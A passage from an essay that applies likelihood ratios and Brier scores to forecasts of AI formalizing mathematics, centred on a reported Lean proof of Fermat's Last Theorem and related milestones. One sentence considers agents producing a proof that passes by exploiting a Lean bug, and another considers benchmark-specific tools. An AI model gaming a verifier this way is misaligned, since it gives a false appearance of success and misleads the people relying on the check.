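Part of what he said is already out of date. He thought the models of the time were "just not that good" at algebraic geometry and number theory, which largely make up the Fermat proof. But he was talking about finding proofs, not formalizing them. He was not working on formalization himself because he expected the tools for it to improve dramatically within a few years.

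His broader point still holds. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reports that in the second round of First Proof, a test of research questions, the best model answered six or seven out of ten basically correctly. The Annals results also fit his observation that different models tend to solve the same problems. Axiom's total equals the overall total, so the other systems added no theorems to those Axiom's had proved. The simplest explanation is that some theorems are harder for every system.

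Uneven results across subjects can also come from the library. The team wrote statements for 8 of the 13 papers in combinatorics, but for only 8 of 54 in algebraic geometry, 2 of 29 in partial differential equations and none of 16 on topological and Lie groups. Even a program that was equally good at every subject would have had no statements to prove on topological and Lie groups.

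## How far the result should move a forecast, and what failure would have shown

A forecaster who learned in September 2026 that Claude had formalized Fermat's Last Theorem had to decide how much to change their mind. The usual tool is the likelihood ratio, the probability of the result under one hypothesis divided by its probability under a rival hypothesis. Multiplying the old odds between the hypotheses by this ratio gives the new odds. If the result was equally likely under both, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay the same, however impressive the result is.

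### A worked example

Suppose that in April 2026 somebody was choosing between the three hypotheses in this table. All the starting numbers are invented.

| Hypothesis | Probability in April | Chance of a full proof by the end of 2026 | Probability after a proof | Probability after no proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad: in 2026, machines can formalize most well-documented mathematics | 10% | 60% | 32% | 5% |
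| Narrow: they can do so only for favourable targets, with heavy spending | 30% | 40% | 65% | 22% |
| Slow: machines are so far behind that a proof before 2029 is very unlikely | 60% | 1% | 3% | 73% |

Even under the broad hypothesis, a proof is only 60% likely, because somebody has to try and then finish by December. Multiplying the first two numbers in each row gives 0.06, 0.12 and 0.006, which add up to 0.186. Dividing each product by that total gives updated probabilities of 32%, 65% and 3% if there is a proof.

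The slow hypothesis loses most of its probability because a proof was 40 times as likely under the narrow hypothesis, and 60 times as likely under the broad one, as under the slow one. But the result hardly helps to choose between broad and narrow. The likelihood ratio between them is 60/40, or 1.5, which moves the odds of broad against narrow from 1:3 to 1:2, so the narrow hypothesis is still twice as probable.

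Raising the chance of a proof under the broad hypothesis from 60% to 100% would increase the ratio only to 2.5, if the chance under the narrow hypothesis stayed at 40%. The 40% is easier to dispute, because it assumes that the theorem was a favourable target. The theorem had an excellent exposition and a company willing to pay, but Buzzard had argued in April that it was an unusually hard target. Somebody who agreed with him might have put the chance at 10%. The ratio would then be 6, and the odds on the broad hypothesis would move from 1:3 to 2:1.

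Unreported failures would weaken the evidence. If a company quietly tries ten famous theorems, with a 20% chance of success on each, it has an 89% chance of at least one success to announce. Nothing suggests that Anthropic did this.

Results on obscure or cheap targets, or on targets that somebody else chose, distinguish better between the two hypotheses. Chen and colleagues list several machine formalizations of less famous material. A single coding agent formalized point-set topology, a standard university subject, in about 130,000 lines, and other groups formalized papers in economics, quantum computation and physics. The Annals Challenge is better evidence than these because the companies didn't choose their own targets. If its 40 proofs out of 50 were five times as likely under the broad hypothesis as under the narrow one (another invented figure), the odds in favor of the broad hypothesis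 would rise from 1:2 to 5:2.

The same result changes a forecast less if earlier events have already persuaded the forecaster. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog about theoretical computer science, remarked on 9 September that the formalization had "hardly caused a stir". Anyone who had followed the class field theory proof in June had little reason left to believe the slow hypothesis.

### What failure would have shown

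With the numbers in the table, a year without a proof would have raised the probability of the slow hypothesis only from 60% to 73%. The change is small because this forecaster already thought failure was 81% likely. But a year could end without a proof in several ways, and some would have been much more informative than others.

*FormaTheoria* (2026) describes a system that builds Lean theories from published mathematics and is aimed at the classification of finite simple groups. When its prover stops working on a theorem, it reports success, failure, a missing dependency or a conflict. Knowing which of these outcomes ended a project is more useful than knowing only that it ended.

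If nobody makes a serious attempt, the absence of a proof is hardly evidence about what machines can do. In January 2026, when Buzzard knew of no project on the theorem except his own, the lack of a machine-written proof mostly reflected where companies were spending their money.

Claude's early attempts failed because coordination among the agents collapsed. Someone who saw only those attempts would probably have wrongly concluded that the model could not do the mathematics. The collapse was weak evidence about the model because it was likely either way. Suppose that, under the old setup, coordination had a 95% chance of collapsing if the model was too weak and an 80% chance if it was strong enough. The likelihood ratio is about 1.2, so someone who had put the probability that the model was too weak at 50% would raise it to only 54%.

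The code those agents left behind was better evidence, since some of it was sound enough to end up in the final proof. DAPLab says that its platform "made it possible" for Claude to produce the proof. If so, the earlier agents failed mainly because of their setup, though Anthropic may also have changed the model between attempts.

If the agents had failed because definitions were missing, that would have counted heavily against the broad hypothesis, because much of modern mathematics needs definitions that Mathlib lacks. The signs would have been well-organized agents that could not state the next theorem, or definitions that compiled but were useless in later proofs. Buzzard predicted this kind of failure in his April argument. Even so, the obstacle might have been specific to one route. The Imperial project's route, for example, needs Hilbert modular forms, but the agents apparently managed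 without them.

Finding a real gap in the published proof would have been an achievement for the machine, even though a forecast question about a finished proof might have resolved to no. Getting stuck, however, would have been weak evidence of a gap. On Xena, Buzzard put his confidence in the proof at 99.9%. If agents get stuck on half of all sound proofs and on every unsound one, getting stuck on this one would have raised the chance that it was at fault from 0.1% to about 0.2%. To make a convincing case for a gap, the agents would have had to identify a false step, ideally with a counterexample.

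Anthropic's published timeline has a small example of the difference. On the evening of 9 August, Claude had described a statement about two maps as "false in general" and was about to soften this to "not clear", because it knew only that the proof broke down. The statement was roughly that if the coordinates of the first map are combinations of the coordinates of the second, and the first map sends only finitely many points to any one place, then so does the second. Claude then found a counterexample on a line. The first map sends each point u to the ratio 1 : u, so different points go to different places, while the second sends the whole line to a single point. A claim that Wiles's proof had a gap would have needed evidence of this kind, although this statement was not part of his argument.

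The agents might also have announced a proof that failed its final check. If that check had found that one card relied on an unproved statement, the agents could have tried to prove the statement, and a short delay would have been little evidence against them. A proof that relied on a bug in Lean, like the spoof that Trail of Bits published, would have been worse. People would then have learned that the agents could find a bug, but not whether they could formalize the theorem honestly.

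### Missed dates in human-led projects

Ending 2029 without a full proof would have been consistent with the Imperial project's plan. Even missing the deadline for the promised reduction to 1980s results would have been little evidence of what machines can do.

How long such projects take depends mostly on how many people take part and how good the code has to be. According to Math Scholar's *AI software completes a formal proof of Fermat’s Last Theorem*, Flyspeck, the project to check the proof of the Kepler conjecture, ran from 2003 to 2014. Those eleven years reflect one group's work with the software of the time. Buzzard explained on Manifold that code moves slowly from his repository into Mathlib partly because Mathlib's maintainers are fussier than he is.

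If people do most of the work, a missed deadline is weak evidence about what AI models can do. The team would be about as likely to miss it with strong models as with weak ones, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. The ratio would be further from 1 if the team had handed most of the work to machines, but then one would have to ask how the machines had failed.

### Scoring the forecasts

The Brier score measures how far a probability was from the outcome. If f is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, the score is

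(f − o)².

A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible forecast scores 1. Somebody who always answers 50% scores 0.25 every time.

In April 2026, traders on Manifold gave a 63% chance that Fermat's Last Theorem would have a Lean proof by the end of 2028. If that question resolves yes, the forecast's Brier score will be (0.63 − 1)² = 0.137, where lower is better. The October 2025 price of 78% would score better, at 0.048. But 0.137 would be a good score for a 63% forecast, since a forecaster whose 63% predictions come true 63% of the time averages 0.233 on them.

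The score does not depend on how early the event came. Anthropic published the code almost 28 months before the deadline, but the traders would have scored the same 0.137 if it had appeared on the last day. At a constant monthly rate, their price implied about a 23% chance of the event by the end of 2026. That forecast scores 0.59, so by that measure they expected the event much too late.

The 9% price on a Mathlib merge in 2026 scores (0.09 − 0)² = 0.008 if nobody merges a proof by the end of the year. Read as a forecast that somebody would formalize the theorem in 2026, as the question's title suggests, the same 9% scores (0.09 − 1)² = 0.83. The fair score is 0.008, because the traders were betting under the written rule, which required a merge. Buzzard had warned them that a quick merge was unlikely, citing Floris van Doorn's Carleson project, whose main theorem nobody was working to merge.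 Because the traders had this reason to bet against a merge whatever they thought of AI, a score of 0.008 would not show that they had foreseen anything about AI.

### The olympiad bet and other milestones

An earlier public disagreement concerned whether an AI would win a gold medal by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, the AI safety researcher Christiano (2022) put the probability below 8%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, known for his warnings about advanced AI, put it at 16% or higher. A Manifold question about the bet later resolved yes, with Christiano's confirmation.

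If the forecasts were exactly 8% and 16%, an AI winning gold was twice as likely on Yudkowsky's view as on Christiano's. Christiano had called this one bit of "epistemic credit", since a bit is a factor of 2. If no AI had won gold, the ratio in Christiano's favour would have been 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1, an eighth of a bit. One commenter objected that nobody should double their trust in Yudkowsky because of one bet that neither man had studied closely, and Christiano largely agreed.

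Christiano also wrote in advance that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. That would move the odds from 1:3 to 2:3, a likelihood ratio of 2. But he expected to learn little about whether progress is smooth in crowded fields, because few people had invested in theorem proving. The bet also had a version of the Mathlib problem, since the official challenge required developers to release their AI publicly before the contest. Yudkowsky therefore said that his forecast was about technical capability.

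Manifold's *Will AI solve one of 129 major mathematical conjectures before year X* sets a harder milestone, and its list includes the Riemann Hypothesis. In December 2025, traders gave a 13% chance of a solution before 2027. Alpöge announced his proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in November 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, the organization that develops Lean had "full confidence" in it. But under the market's rules, joint work probably won't count unless AI did more than 90% of it, so the question could still resolve no.

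| Milestone | Probability | Brier score if the answer is yes |
|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean by the end of 2028 | 63% | 0.137 |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 (Yudkowsky) | 16% | 0.706 |
| AI solves one of 129 conjectures before 2027 | 13% | 0.757 |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 (Christiano) | 8% | 0.846 |

These milestones arrived earlier than most of the forecasts implied, but they are not a fair sample, because people return to old forecasts when a milestone is reached and seldom write about milestones that haven't been reached.

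Even so, there are reasons to expect AI to reach famous targets early. A famous target attracts many attempts, and only one has to succeed. If ten teams each have an independent 10% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65%, so a forecaster who considers only one team will be far too pessimistic. The olympiad bet gave AI four contests, and commenters pointed out that the problems in some years happen to suit machines. Forecasters also tend to extrapolate from the current level of effort. When companies start spending heavily on a target, past progress is a poor guide to how soon it will be reached.

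### Does fame spoil the test?

Fame helps attract that spending, so AI may succeed on a famous theorem long before it succeeds on ordinary ones. Mohammed Abouzaid, who initiated the First Proof test, argues in Harvard Gazette's *When you do the math, humans still rule* (2026) that companies favour results they can measure with automated systems. Fermat's Last Theorem is an ideal target for them because it is widely known and a program can check the proof.

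A test stops measuring general ability if developers build tools that work only on that test. In the discussion of the olympiad bet, a former contestant argued that existing algebra software could solve most of the geometry problems once somebody translated them into equations. A machine could therefore earn a third of the points in some years with almost no general ability.

There is little sign of this with Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic describes the model as general-purpose, and Prove2Me works for any theorem people can state in Lean. The same platform handled Vinogradov's theorem, and machines had proved the 40 Annals theorems within seven weeks of the end of the Fermat run. Fame probably brought the proof forward by months rather than years, since less famous theorems followed so soon.

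In a lecture on 9 October, Terence Tao criticized "blind optimization of problem-solving alone" as harmful to mathematics, according to The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*. He sees solving problems as a means to broader ends. A famous problem was a good test of mathematicians partly because they usually had to develop new understanding to solve it, and a machine-written proof need not give anyone that understanding.

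First Proof keeps its problems secret until their release, so they can't attract the effort that famous problems do. For the first round, eleven mathematicians chose ten problems that they had recently solved but not published. They released the problems on 5 February 2026 and planned to release the solutions eight days later, so no company could spend months preparing. But nobody can bet for years on a problem they have never seen. If a forecast question instead names a source of future problems, such as the papers that a journal will publish in a given year, people can bet years ahead without giving companies a known problem to prepare for.

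### Forecasts after 4 September 2026

After the announcement, forecasters still thought it unlikely that anyone would soon solve the hardest open problems. According to Understanding AI, superforecasters, who have unusually accurate records, gave a 10% chance that somebody would solve an "additional" Millennium problem by the end of 2026. There are seven of these problems, each with a million-dollar prize. The superforecasters probably made this forecast after OpenAI announced a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September, since it refers to an "additional" problem. Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, another of the seven, might come in 2050. If Alpöge's proof in November counts as a solution, the superforecasters' 10% forecast scores 0.81.

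They may still have taken the Fermat result into account. They were forecasting the discovery of new proofs, and formalizing a known proof is only weak evidence about that. We also can't tell from a single figure how much they had changed their forecast since August.

Between April and September, Buzzard went from doubting that a full proof would be formalized by 2029 to expecting machines to keep up with formalizing new research, but he gave no probability.

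The result should also raise forecasts about arbitrary proofs, but only moderately. By November 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus was 85% that AI would be able to formalize arbitrary published proofs before 2030. Suppose a machine-written proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 2026 was twice as likely if AI will have this ability before 2030 as if it won't. Somebody at 85% should then move to 92%, and a sceptic at 20% to 33%.
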